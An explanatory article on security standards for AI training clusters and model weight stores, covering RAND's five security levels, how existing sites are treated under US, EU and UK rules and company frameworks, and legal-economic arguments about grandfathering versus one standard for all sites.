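# Security standards for existing and new AI training clusters and model weight stores

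## What has to be protected, and what counts as an existing site

Security standards for AI training clusters and weight stores are rules on how companies guard the sites where they train their most capable AI models and store the resulting files. A training cluster is the set of linked AI chips, with their network and storage, used to train a model. It may fill one data centre or several. A weight store is any system that holds the files produced by training, including backups and the copies used to serve users. Companies already run many such sites, so whoever writes a stricter standard must also decide whether those sites have to meet it, by what date and with what exceptions.

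### Weights, checkpoints and their copies

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training gradually adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can run the model. Training takes weeks or months, and hardware fails during that time, so the training software saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, and engineers can restart from the latest one. A checkpoint from the end of the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

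*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the policy research organisation RAND, gave two reasons for protecting weights ahead of everything else an AI company owns. First, they are the product of expensive training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a model from stolen weights cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Second, weights are easier to protect than most related assets. The files run to terabytes, so a monitoring system has some chance of detecting a transfer, and hardly anyone needs to read them in full. By contrast, an engineer can remember a model's architecture. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, makes the same point about research ideas in general, some of which a person can give away in a brief conversation. A standard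 for sites therefore protects weights much better than know-how.

Covered weights are the weights of any model capable enough for the standard in question to apply. RAND excludes models that anyone can already download, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing.

Copies multiply as a model moves from training into use. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection:

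- training itself
- research on the trained model, such as fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose)
- the company's internal use
- the public service
- installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises

Some copies of the weights are kept outside all of these. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, said in a talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected the practice to become less common (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). RAND lists forgotten copies as a separate attack route: backups that the security team does not know about, a researcher's "temporary" duplicate, checkpoints left over from training. Its examples from other industries include Uber, where attackers reached user data through backups in a less secure part of the company's systems. RAND concludes that a thief can take the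 weights from one badly guarded copy, however thorough the security elsewhere. Exempting even one old site can therefore weaken a model's protection.

A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers, repair safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal on who should get access to which models, notes that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The new holder can remove safety mechanisms, retrain the model, compress it to run more cheaply and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The proposal is about weights that developers release on purpose, but the same argument applies to stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that closed models are on average more capable than open ones,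 and that a thief would face none of the legal and commercial pressures that make legitimate developers more cautious.

It is hard to say how often this has happened. According to the same report, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The two counts are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weakly reassuring, though, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Because the loss is permanent, an upgrade after a theft protects only what the thief has not yet taken.

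### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is also the source of the scale of security levels that most later discussion uses. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 ways of getting at weights ("attack vectors") in nine categories. They include unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribery, tampered hardware and armed break-in. The experts helped score how feasible each attack was, from 1 to 5, for each of five classes of attacker. The study first placed each protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it blocks, then adjusted the placements after further rounds of consultation. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

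| Level | Attackers the level should stop | Some measures that first appear there |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random | Access control, multifactor login, the ordinary physical security of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, encryption keys in a management system, monitoring of copies across the network |
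| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, company insiders | Central weight storage, narrow software interfaces to the weights, sign-off by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (chip features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the host machine during processing) |
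| SL5 | The handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers |

Eight of the 38 attacks were rated as probably infeasible for the three weakest classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. A site designed for SL3 may have no specific defence against any of them, because its designers had no reason to include one.

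*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) credits RAND with the term SL5 and describes the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. AI developers use the scale more loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying that it follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels, but not the concrete measures. Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 with quite different equipment. RAND offers the measures as information for security teams and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A rule that simply requires "SL4" would therefore leave unclear whether an older site must have every listed measure or may stop the attacker by other means.

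The upper end of the scale is also the least settled. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. By August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models. It describes these as feasible today with proven technology if the operator accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The proposal does not cover training, and it starts from a new design. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states it publicly. If she was right, very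 few sites would have met an SL4 requirement that year.

### Five kinds of requirement

Each level includes measures that require very different kinds of engineering. Sorting them by what the owner or developer has to change helps when making decisions about existing and new sites. The examples below come from RAND.

- The building: guards and locks, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, and from SL4 some protection against eavesdropping on the signals that electronic equipment gives off.
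- The chips and other hardware: confidential computing, specialised devices at every external connection to the weights, and at SL5 formal verification (mathematical proof of correct design) for key components.
- The network: encrypted transfer at SL2, isolated weight storage at SL4, and at SL5 a storage network with no connection to the outside world except for the copies in production use.
- The software: fast updates, logs of every sensitive interaction, and interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy it.
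- The staff: security training, an insider threat programme, occasional integrity tests, and fewer people with access. Some of RAND's experts wanted that number down in the low tens, and others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The sorting is rough. For instance, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a weight store belongs under both equipment and network. But the kinds differ in how quickly they can be changed. A company can withdraw an employee's access to the weights in an afternoon. RAND warns that SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up, that SL5 means rethinking how companies build them, and that some of this work may take years. A rule that exempts "existing sites" without further detail exempts all five kinds, so it also excuses the site from new rules on passwords and staff access, even if its drafters had only walls and chips in mind.

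### What "existing" refers to

An existing site is one in operation before a rule takes effect, and a new site is one built, or counted as rebuilt, afterwards. But a data centre changes piece by piece. Its owner may replace the chips several times during the building's life. Developers load one model after another onto the same chips, and often rent the space from another company. "Existing" could therefore refer to the building, a batch of chips, a copy of the weights, the model, or the contract between the developer and the owner. Legislators have to choose one, as the United States Congress did when it defined a "new" data centre for federal agencies.

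An invented case shows how much depends on the definition of "existing". A hall opens in 2023, and a developer rents it that year under a contract through 2028. In spring 2026, the owner refits the hall with new chips. The developer trains a model there from November 2026 to March 2027. A strict standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and exempts whatever is "existing".

| What "existing" refers to | Date that counts | Result on 1 April 2027 |
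|---|---|---|
| The building | 2023 | Exempt |
| The chips | Spring 2026 | Exempt |
| The copy of the weights | The date of each copy | Checkpoints from 2026 exempt, later ones and the finished weights not |
| The model | March 2027 | Not exempt |
| The contract | 2023 | Exempt until the contract ends in 2028 |

Small changes to the facts can change what counts as new. If the standard had taken effect a year earlier, the chips would count as new, though the building would still count as old. If the developer copies a 2025 model into the hall in 2028, that is a new copy of an old model. If it then trains the model further, somebody has to decide whether the result is still the same model, and the developer has an interest in saying yes.

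The readings also favour different companies. An exemption tied to the building favours the companies that owned the most floor space when the rule took effect, and it covers future models for as long as the building stands. An exemption tied to the contract favours companies with long leases, and might prompt a rush to sign them before the rule starts. Tying the exemption to the copy has the odd result, shown in the table, that two checkpoints from one training run can sit in the same store under different rules.

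RAND bases the need for security on what a model can do, not on the age of the data hall, which suggests that the model's age should decide what counts as existing. But exempting only old models would give the owner of an old hall little relief, since the next model will be new and the owner will have to pay for the full upgrade or lose the work. Because the risk comes from the weights but much of the cost is in upgrading the building, a single definition of "existing" seems unlikely to keep both low.

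### Transition rules

Legislators have six main ways of treating existing sites, and they can combine several of them.

- Full exemption, also known as grandfathering: sites already in operation keep to the older requirements, with no end date.
- Upgrade trigger: an existing site counts as new once its owner substantially changes or expands it. In the invented case, the 2026 refit would escape the trigger unless the clause looked back to work done before the rule took effect.
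- Retrofit deadline: existing sites get until a fixed date to meet the new requirement. The date can vary with the kind of requirement, perhaps a few months for staff access and several years for construction.
- Compensating control: the regulator accepts a substitute safeguard where the owner cannot fit the required one. RAND cautions that extra strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, which suggests that a substitute should block the same attack as the measure it replaces.
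- Relocation of the weights: the old site stays as it is, and the developer moves all covered weights to a site that meets the standard. The move has to include backups and leftover checkpoints, or the old site remains a weight store.
- The same rule for all at once: every site that holds covered weights must meet the standard from the day it takes effect, whatever its age, and a site that falls short may not hold them.

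## Which rules apply today, and how they treat existing sites

In late 2026, each law or standard on this subject covers only part of it. Some protect model weights but barely cover buildings, others protect data centres without mentioning weights, and much of the technical guidance is voluntary. A memorandum from the White House budget office came closest to setting separate security rules for existing and new data centres, but it applied only to the US government's data centres and expired in September 2026.

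### The US rule for federal data centres

The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum requirements for the security and reliability of federal agencies' data centres. OMB did so on 14 January 2025 in memorandum M-25-03, *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (Martorana, 2025). The memorandum defines a data centre as new if an agency establishes, substantially upgrades or substantially expands it after that date. Substantial changes are those to the power supply, cooling, physical security, networking, IT equipment or the size of the space that houses the equipment. Every other data centre is "existing", including one that an agency refitted shortly before the memorandum.

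This is a broad upgrade trigger. The list names kinds of change without saying how large they must be, so an agency that replaces a tenth of its servers has to judge whether that is substantial. If a rule for AI sites copied the wording, most training clusters would probably become new sites the next time their owners replaced the chips. Because the list includes physical security, an owner who voluntarily improves the locks and fences may also turn an existing site into a new one and take on every other duty that applies to new sites. Those extra duties were light in M-25-03, but if they were as expensive as meeting SL4, some owners might delay improving their physical security.

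Agencies seem to have read the definition narrowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the 21 agencies that had data centres, and 16 of them reported having no new ones (*Federal Data Centers*, November 2026). At least some of those 16 had probably changed the network or IT equipment at their sites since January 2025 but did not think of a refitted data centre as new.

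The memorandum gave agencies one year, until 14 January 2026, to meet the requirements at the new and existing sites they ran themselves. For sites run by contractors, the deadline was that date or the first renewal, extension or replacement of the contract, whichever came later, and even then agencies had to comply only "to the greatest extent practicable". The delay spared agencies from reopening contracts midway. But the memorandum expired on 30 September 2026, so the delay became a full exemption for any contract, such as a long lease, that ran past that date without one of these changes.

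What existing sites had to do depended on the requirement:

| Requirement | New sites | Existing sites | Agencies that fully met it by August 2026, according to GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central decisions by the agency's chief information officer | Required | Required | 10 of 21 |
| Automated monitoring of operations | Required | Advised where cost-effective | 10 of 21 |
| Expert assessment of energy and water use | Required | Not required | 0 of the 5 agencies with new sites |
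| Managing the risk of downtime | Required | Required | 2 of 21 |
| Information security and physical security | Required | Required | 4 of 21 |

The softer wording for existing sites covered monitoring tools and energy, but not security. For physical security, agencies had to follow a process set by the government's Interagency Security Committee, in which they assess the risks to each building and choose countermeasures to match. An old site could therefore meet the requirement with different equipment from a new one. Agencies were to identify where their existing data centres fell short and take those gaps into account when planning new ones. Martorana's one general concession was to let each agency decide how quickly to move, given the "potential significant cost" of changing or acquiring sites.

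The rule covered data centres that agencies or their contractors operated, including rented space in shared commercial buildings. It generally excluded private data centres whose only link to the government was a cloud service sold to many kinds of customers, so it left out most of the places where companies train AI models.

#### What agencies reported and what auditors found

In July 2025, halfway to the deadline, agencies described their own progress in the *FDCEA Compliance Report*. Fourteen said they followed the physical security process, four said they did so partially, and six others had no data centres or gave no answer. NASA said funding shortfalls had left some of its data centres without controls such as security cameras. Cameras are among the easiest things to add to an old building, so the obstacle there was the budget more than the engineering. The Department of Homeland Security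 thought some of the commercial sites where it rented space might fall short. The Treasury left each data centre to the bureau that owned it and had no central process for checking. Even the Department of Energy, which answered yes, had a few sites that reported "no" or "partially".

GAO's results a year later were much worse, with four agencies fully meeting the security requirement and 17 partly meeting it. The two sets of figures measure different things, since GAO also looked at information security and wanted documents as proof. The answers on downtime are easier to compare. In July 2025, seven agencies said they had fully implemented measures to meet their uptime targets. By August 2026, GAO judged that only two fully met the requirement. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* names them as the Department of Justice and the Social Security Administration,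 and only the latter was among the seven. GAO's test was broader than the question the agencies had answered, but the gap is still large enough to make self-reporting a poor basis for deciding whether an old AI site meets current standards.

#### The law lapsed

Congress did not renew the Act. The memorandum expired on 30 September 2026 and the provisions it rested on expired on 1 October, less than nine months after the main deadline. GAO asked Congress to reauthorise or replace the law, and made no recommendations to the agencies because they no longer had a requirement to meet.

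The lapse was foreseeable by June, when Gizmodo's *US Government Reportedly Allowing Federal Data Center Rules to Expire* relayed a Wired report that the government had no clear plan for a successor. A federal employee told Wired that no earlier data centre policy had expired without years of work on the next one. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* lists three federal technology programmes and laws that the Senate voted in August to extend, but not the data centre law. Congress had passed the original law as part of an annual defence authorisation act. The next such act, for fiscal year 2027, was still unfinished in late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

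Agencies still have security duties at their old data centres, because M-25-03 took those duties from a general information security statute and from the Interagency Security Committee, neither of which depends on the memorandum. The distinction between new and existing sites, the deadline, and the duty to report no longer apply. Straight Arrow News' *Federal data center rules expire in September* identifies reporting as the main loss for security, because officials will find it harder to verify that sites are protected.

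### Technical guidance from NIST and ETSI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started on guidance specifically for AI data centres. It published a first draft, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. The draft compares AI data centres with the supercomputers used in science, for which NIST already has security guidance, and looks for threats that the older guidance misses. It reports a lack of established standards, guidelines and best practices specific to AI data centre security.

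The draft divides the computing environment into four zones: one for computing, one for storage, one for access from outside and one for management. Among its suggestions are:

- logging of requests to a model and of the model's responses
- continuous checks on every user, device and program, even inside the network
- chips that verify a machine's software before it starts
- confidential computing
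- human approval before a model goes into service

It mentions that some high-security sites can limit how fast data passes through their gateways, which RAND lists as an SL4 measure when hardware enforces it. It also describes attacks on firmware, the low-level software built into a machine's components. These attacks can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk, so a refit that changes only the software may leave an earlier intrusion in place.

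AI companies do not have to follow SP 800-239. NIST writes guidelines for federal agencies, and other organisations may use them voluntarily. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, which NIST intends as groundwork for later guidelines. It does not cover the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain or staff, which NIST has assigned to a separate project. Of the five kinds of requirement in RAND's levels, the draft therefore deals mainly with hardware, networks and software.

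Guo and Tomlinson do not separate old sites from new ones in their draft, although one of their recommendations is much easier to follow at a new site. They advise owners to build security into a data centre from the start because this lowers the cost of fixing problems later. The owner of a hall that opened in 2023 can do this only for the next refit. They also discuss models trained across several linked data centres, where attackers may target the connections, but they do not consider what should happen when one linked site is older and less secure than the rest.

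The European standards body ETSI has gone further towards a testable list. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the machines and software that developers use to train and run models. It uses "shall" for requirements a platform must meet to conform and "should" for advice. A conforming platform starts up only with verified software, prevents customers who share a chip from accessing each other's data, and blocks remote login to accounts with full control of the system. Its physical ports for debugging (testing a machine from the inside) are disabled after manufacture.

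TS 104 033 recommends but does not require several measures that matter for weight theft, including detecting abnormal network traffic and being able to tie decryption of a model to one particular chip. A platform designer could leave out both and still claim to conform. RAND, by contrast, puts monitoring of copies across the network at SL2, so conformity with TS 104 033 would not by itself show that a site had reached even that level.

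The specification is for designers, so it applies only indirectly to sites already running. Its general requirements do not distinguish between old and new platforms, and they set no date for upgrading old ones. The owner of older machines can compare them with the list, but some items, such as secure start-up, depend on choices the manufacturer has already made. When the specification came out in June 2026, ETSI (2026) described the requirements as mandatory and said that they would support compliance with laws including the EU AI Act. They are mandatory only for conformity with the specification, which a company is free to ignore unless a law or contract requires it.

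### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market, have a binding duty to secure both the weights and the places that hold them. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

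The Act does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, gives some guidance. Under the recital, protection should last for the model's entire lifecycle and take account of theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases. Providers could achieve this by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, with physical access controls where appropriate. The measures should suit the circumstances and the risks. An old building could therefore comply by different means from a new one, but providers and regulators could disagree about whether a particular building complies.

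The transition rule depends on the model's age. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) gave models already on the market by then until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a guide to the amended text, the amendment restructured the timetable in Article 113. The extra time for older models comes from Article 111.

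The EU therefore defines "existing" by the model, one of the term's five possible meanings. A provider that released a model in late 2025 gets no extra time for keeping it in an old hall, while one that keeps a 2024 model in a new hall may wait until August 2027 to comply. The delay matters most for stores that hold only older models, such as archives and forgotten backups.

Other parts of the same Act treat existing systems differently. The European Commission described an upgrade trigger for "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring. Under this trigger, the rules apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect only if someone significantly modifies it, although systems for public authorities also face a fixed deadline. The Act's bans on the practices EU legislators considered most harmful applied to every system as soon as they took effect, whatever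 the system's age.

Most of the detail on weight security is in a voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure adequately, according to the copy of the code at cop-reader.pages.dev. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code covers physical security and insiders as well as cyberattacks. Each provider sets a security goal that defines which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. Under the code, providers should also keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, which would help them find the stray copies described earlier. The code does not require providers to reach SL4 or SL5.

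The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. How much an old site has to change will depend on how strictly the Commission reads "adequate".

### Other American and British legislation

California regulates weight security through disclosure. As enacted in September 2025, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they approach a list of risks, including the cybersecurity practices they use to prevent anyone from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. Developers choose their own practices but must follow what they publish. The Act sets no standard for buildings and doesn't treat older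 sites separately, so a developer can write its framework to allow lower security in an old hall. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with agreed changes to come, moved towards the same model.

Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the Department of Defense must develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires. These requirements apply to developers through their contracts, so a company could upgrade only the sites that serve the military.

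The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend the security rules for essential services to data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own use. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Because coverage depends on size, existing data centres would come under the rules on the same terms as new ones. The bill contains no special protection for model weights, and the operator of a training cluster would have the same basic duties as the operator of a large data centre that hosts company email.

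### What AI companies promise

The companies' own frameworks are more specific about weights than most of these laws. They usually promise stronger protection for a model once it reaches a certain level of capability. None of the three frameworks below exempts older buildings. Their main limits concern which attackers they cover and the conditions under which their commitments apply.

Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, which it has since replaced, Anthropic promised to protect models at its third safety level against most attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. The promise did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, which RAND's two highest levels are meant to address. Anthropic also had to document how a model would meet the standard even when it ran in a partner's data centre with different safeguards.

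Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and the framework says Google's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. The company could therefore keep a site at a lower level because its competitors had not upgraded theirs.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two thresholds. A model that reaches the lower one, "High", needs security controls that meet a matching standard. If a model reaches the upper one, "Critical", OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified sufficient controls. In August 2026, it paused internal work on one model wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls.

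## The view that every site holding the weights must meet one standard at once

The simplest transition rule makes no allowance for existing sites, which must meet the standard from its first day or give up the weights.

The case for this rule starts with the fact that the harm from a theft depends on which model is stolen, so it is just as great when the weights come from a site that opened before the rule. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival state could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage by stealing weights.

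Copies of one model often sit at sites with very different levels of security. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, notes that training usually runs on uniform, purpose-built clusters. To serve users, companies instead spread a model across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, and keep the same file in use for millions of requests. The least protected copy may therefore be at a serving site, which a rule limited to training clusters would not cover.

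### The weakest copy

Suppose a developer keeps the same weights at four sites. Three are new, and each has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. The fourth is old and has a 10% chance. These figures are invented, and they assume the risks at each site are independent. The chance that all four sites get through the year without a theft is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 87.3%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 12.7%.

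| Case | Risk at each new site | Risk at the old site | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 10% | 12.7% |
| New sites made ten times safer | 0.1% | 10% | 10.3% |
| Old site brought up to the others | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| Weights removed from the old site | 1% | None | 3.0% |

Making the new sites ten times safer lowers the total by only 2.4 percentage points, while upgrading the old site lowers it by 8.7. Even perfect security at the new sites would leave the total at 10%. The second row of the table shows the result of a very strict standard that exempts existing sites, and the third shows the result of a much milder standard that applies to every site.

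The view requires every site to meet the standard at once because a later upgrade can't undo a theft. On the same figures, if the old site stays as it is for three years, the chance of at least one theft over that time is about 33%, compared with 11% if all four sites have a 1% annual risk from the start.

Real sites are less independent than this because they often share administrators, software and suppliers. An employee with access to all four can sell the weights however secure the buildings are. If shared weaknesses add a separate 5% chance of theft, the total is 17.0% before the old site's upgrade and 8.7% after it. The upgrade then roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it by more than two thirds.

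The arithmetic also doesn't show that the old site needs an identical standard. If cheaper measures cut that site's risk from 10% to 3%, the original total would fall to 5.9%, most of the way to 3.9%. The arithmetic is therefore a strong argument for dealing with the worst site first, but a weaker one for making every site the same.

### When the attacker can choose the site

So far, every site has faced the same amount of attack. If an attacker instead makes one serious attempt a year, the percentages can be read as the chance that the attempt succeeds. An attacker who picks a site at random has an average chance of 3.25%, but one who knows which site is weakest will choose it and have a 10% chance. Making the new sites ten times safer does not reduce that 10% risk, because the attacker will still choose the old site. Upgrading the old site cuts the risk to 1%.

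The risk at the old site could even rise. If attackers make four attempts a year, one at each site, the total risk is 12.7%, as before. If they respond to better security at the new sites by making all four attempts at the old one, the total risk rises to about 34%. That assumes defenders learn nothing from failed attempts, so the real figure would probably be lower. Some shift towards the exempt site still seems likely.

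Attackers can pick the weakest site only to the extent that they know which halls hold the weights and how well each one is guarded. A public exemption for older halls makes it easier to tell how well a hall is guarded, since anyone can compare the rule's cut-off date with the year the hall opened. A state agency that scouts its targets for months probably comes close to choosing the weakest site, while a criminal who attacks whatever is reachable is closer to choosing at random.

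### Exemptions and the incentive to prepare

A separate argument, from law and economics, concerns how owners behave before a rule exists. The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow made the best-known version in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that uncertainty about future government action is in many respects like any other business risk, and that leaving owners to deal with it is usually more efficient than having the government protect them from change.

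*Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) explained the reasoning using the example of flood relief. If the government pays for flood damage, people who build on a flood plain keep their profits without bearing their flood losses, so they build too much there. Likewise, if producers expect relief whenever the government bans a harmful product, they will invest too much in making it. Owners worried about the risk can buy insurance, and large companies already spread it among many shareholders.

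In an invented example, a data centre's owner can build in stronger protection now for $50 million or add it later for $150 million, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the law will require it. If existing sites will have to comply, waiting has an expected cost of $75 million, so building it in now is cheaper. If the owner expects existing sites to be exempt, waiting costs nothing. The exemption therefore increases the number of weakly protected data centres that the next rule has to cover.

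Exemptions can also leave owners better off than they were before the rule. Kaplow's example is a ban that applies only to new manufacturers, which shields existing ones from competition. Similarly, if a strict standard makes new halls expensive, the owner of an exempt hall can charge more rent. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, add that exempt owners have a reason to keep old facilities open longer, and a stronger one if they can modernise without meeting the new standard. Filling an exempt hall with the latest chips would be modernisation of this kind.

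Owners can answer that they followed the law in force when they built, and that changing the rules halfway is unfair. Bruce Huber points out in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (2011) that this argument, taken to its extreme, would rule out all legal change. He also asks where reliance on the old law begins, since it is hard to say why a company that has built a factory deserves protection if one that has only planned a factory does not. Kaplow thinks the appeal to expectations is circular, because people expect relief only where governments usually give it.

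The incentive argument has limits, some of which Kaplow states himself. In the 2003 paper he blames "excessive exuberance or carelessness" for some of his statements in 1986, and he stresses that the analysis assumes the reform is good. The argument also applies only to rules that owners can anticipate. RAND published its security levels in 2024, so the owner of a hall designed in 2025 had some warning of what a stricter rule might contain, while the owner of a hall that opened in 2021 had much less. Exempting the older hall can't change how it was designed, but it may lead other owners to expect exemptions from later rules.

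Steven Shavell (2008) gives the main economic reply in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. He argues that owners who complied with the previous rule have already reduced some of the harm, so society gains less from making them change again, and an exemption is sometimes best. In the four-site example, if earlier rules had already reduced the old site's risk to 2%, a further upgrade to 1% would lower the total from 4.9% to 3.9%, which might not justify rebuilding a hall. Shavell's argument is therefore strongest for sites that are only slightly behind, and gives little reason to exempt one that is ten times as risky as the rest.

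Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) made a different complaint, that strict treatment of new products kept people using older, more dangerous ones. US regulators, he observed, made the sponsors of many new products prove safety before selling them, while for old products the agency had to prove danger before it could act. Existing sellers saved money when a new product was delayed, while its sponsor lost money, and safer replacements came late or never.

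For AI sites, this suggests that a regulator might reject a new hall built to SL3 because the law requires SL4, and the developer would then keep training in an exempt hall at SL2, leaving the weights in the less secure building. But Peter Huber's remedy was to judge new and old products by more or less uniform criteria, and he mostly wanted regulators to be less severe with the new ones. A regulator could follow his advice by approving the SL3 hall and leaving the old one alone for now. His argument supports using the same criteria for every site, but doesn't go as far as requiring them all to meet a strict standard immediately.

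### Who holds the view for AI

In AI, people who want one standard for every site are easier to find than people who want it met at once. The clearest call for a single standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that Lisa Thiergart co-leads. In their draft standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues describe a protected network that may link several distant sites, including remote offices, and write that "All facilities must comply with all SL5 requirements". That requirement has no exception for older buildings, so a developer that follows the draft has to upgrade an old data hall or leave it off the network.

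Compliance with the draft is voluntary, and each developer decides which of its models need this protection. Its acknowledgments name Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, and security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the draft, being listed doesn't imply agreement with everything in the document, so the list isn't evidence that these people or their employers hold the view.

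Some researchers reach a similar position by proposing fewer sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of places under extremely strong security, because inspectors monitoring a model's use must monitor every running copy. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments set out security rules for leading developers in more detailed codes and tighten them as models become more dangerous. He also explores a joint project between the United States and its allies to bring the largest training runs together at heavily secured facilities.

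Belfield suggests enforcing such rules by letting only companies that comply buy large numbers of advanced chips. That would put pressure on the owner of an older data center when they next buy chips, but a weight store needs few new chips and could keep operating without complying. His proposals cover companies and training runs, and he doesn't say whether older buildings should get extra time.

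Among official rules, the expired US memorandum on federal data centres came closest to this view. It set the same security requirement for old and new sites, but did not require them to meet it immediately.

### If nobody can comply on the first day

The main objection is that an immediate rule may be impossible to obey. Bruce Huber writes, "No one can comply with a changed rule at the snap of a finger," and asks readers to imagine a law requiring every car on the road to meet the emissions standard for new models by the following January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some security improvements could come fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. Thiergart and colleagues write that the slowest measures "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and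 to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

The federal rule gives some idea of what happens when a deadline is too short. Its security requirement was much less demanding than SL4, yet most agencies had not fully met it months after the deadline.

If hardly any site meets a new standard when it takes effect, developers have to shut down their models, break the law or ask for permission to carry on. A regulator who doesn't want to halt a widely used service will probably grant that permission. Bruce Huber notes that governments can also give existing companies relief without changing the law, by choosing where to enforce it. Waivers and lax enforcement would have the same effect as an exemption. They may be worse than an open exemption, since it would be harder for outsiders to see which sites had been excused, and companies with good lawyers would probably benefit most.

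Supporters of a single standard can reply that it applies only to sites that hold the weights, so no site has to be rebuilt before the standard takes effect. In the example, the owner of the old site can comply by deleting its copy of the weights, which lowers the yearly risk to 3.0%, and can keep using the site for models the standard doesn't cover. This works if the developer has enough capacity at compliant sites. Otherwise, the developer loses some capacity until it builds more, and a strict supporter would accept that loss.

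The reply fails when hardly any site complies, which, by Thiergart's estimate, would have been the case for an SL4 rule in 2025. In that case, lawmakers could set the standard at a level that some sites already meet, or announce a stricter one years before it takes effect. Long notice fits the incentive argument, because owners who know the date have a strong reason to build for it. But the weights remain exposed until then, and Kaplow warns that investors may rush to build under the old rules.

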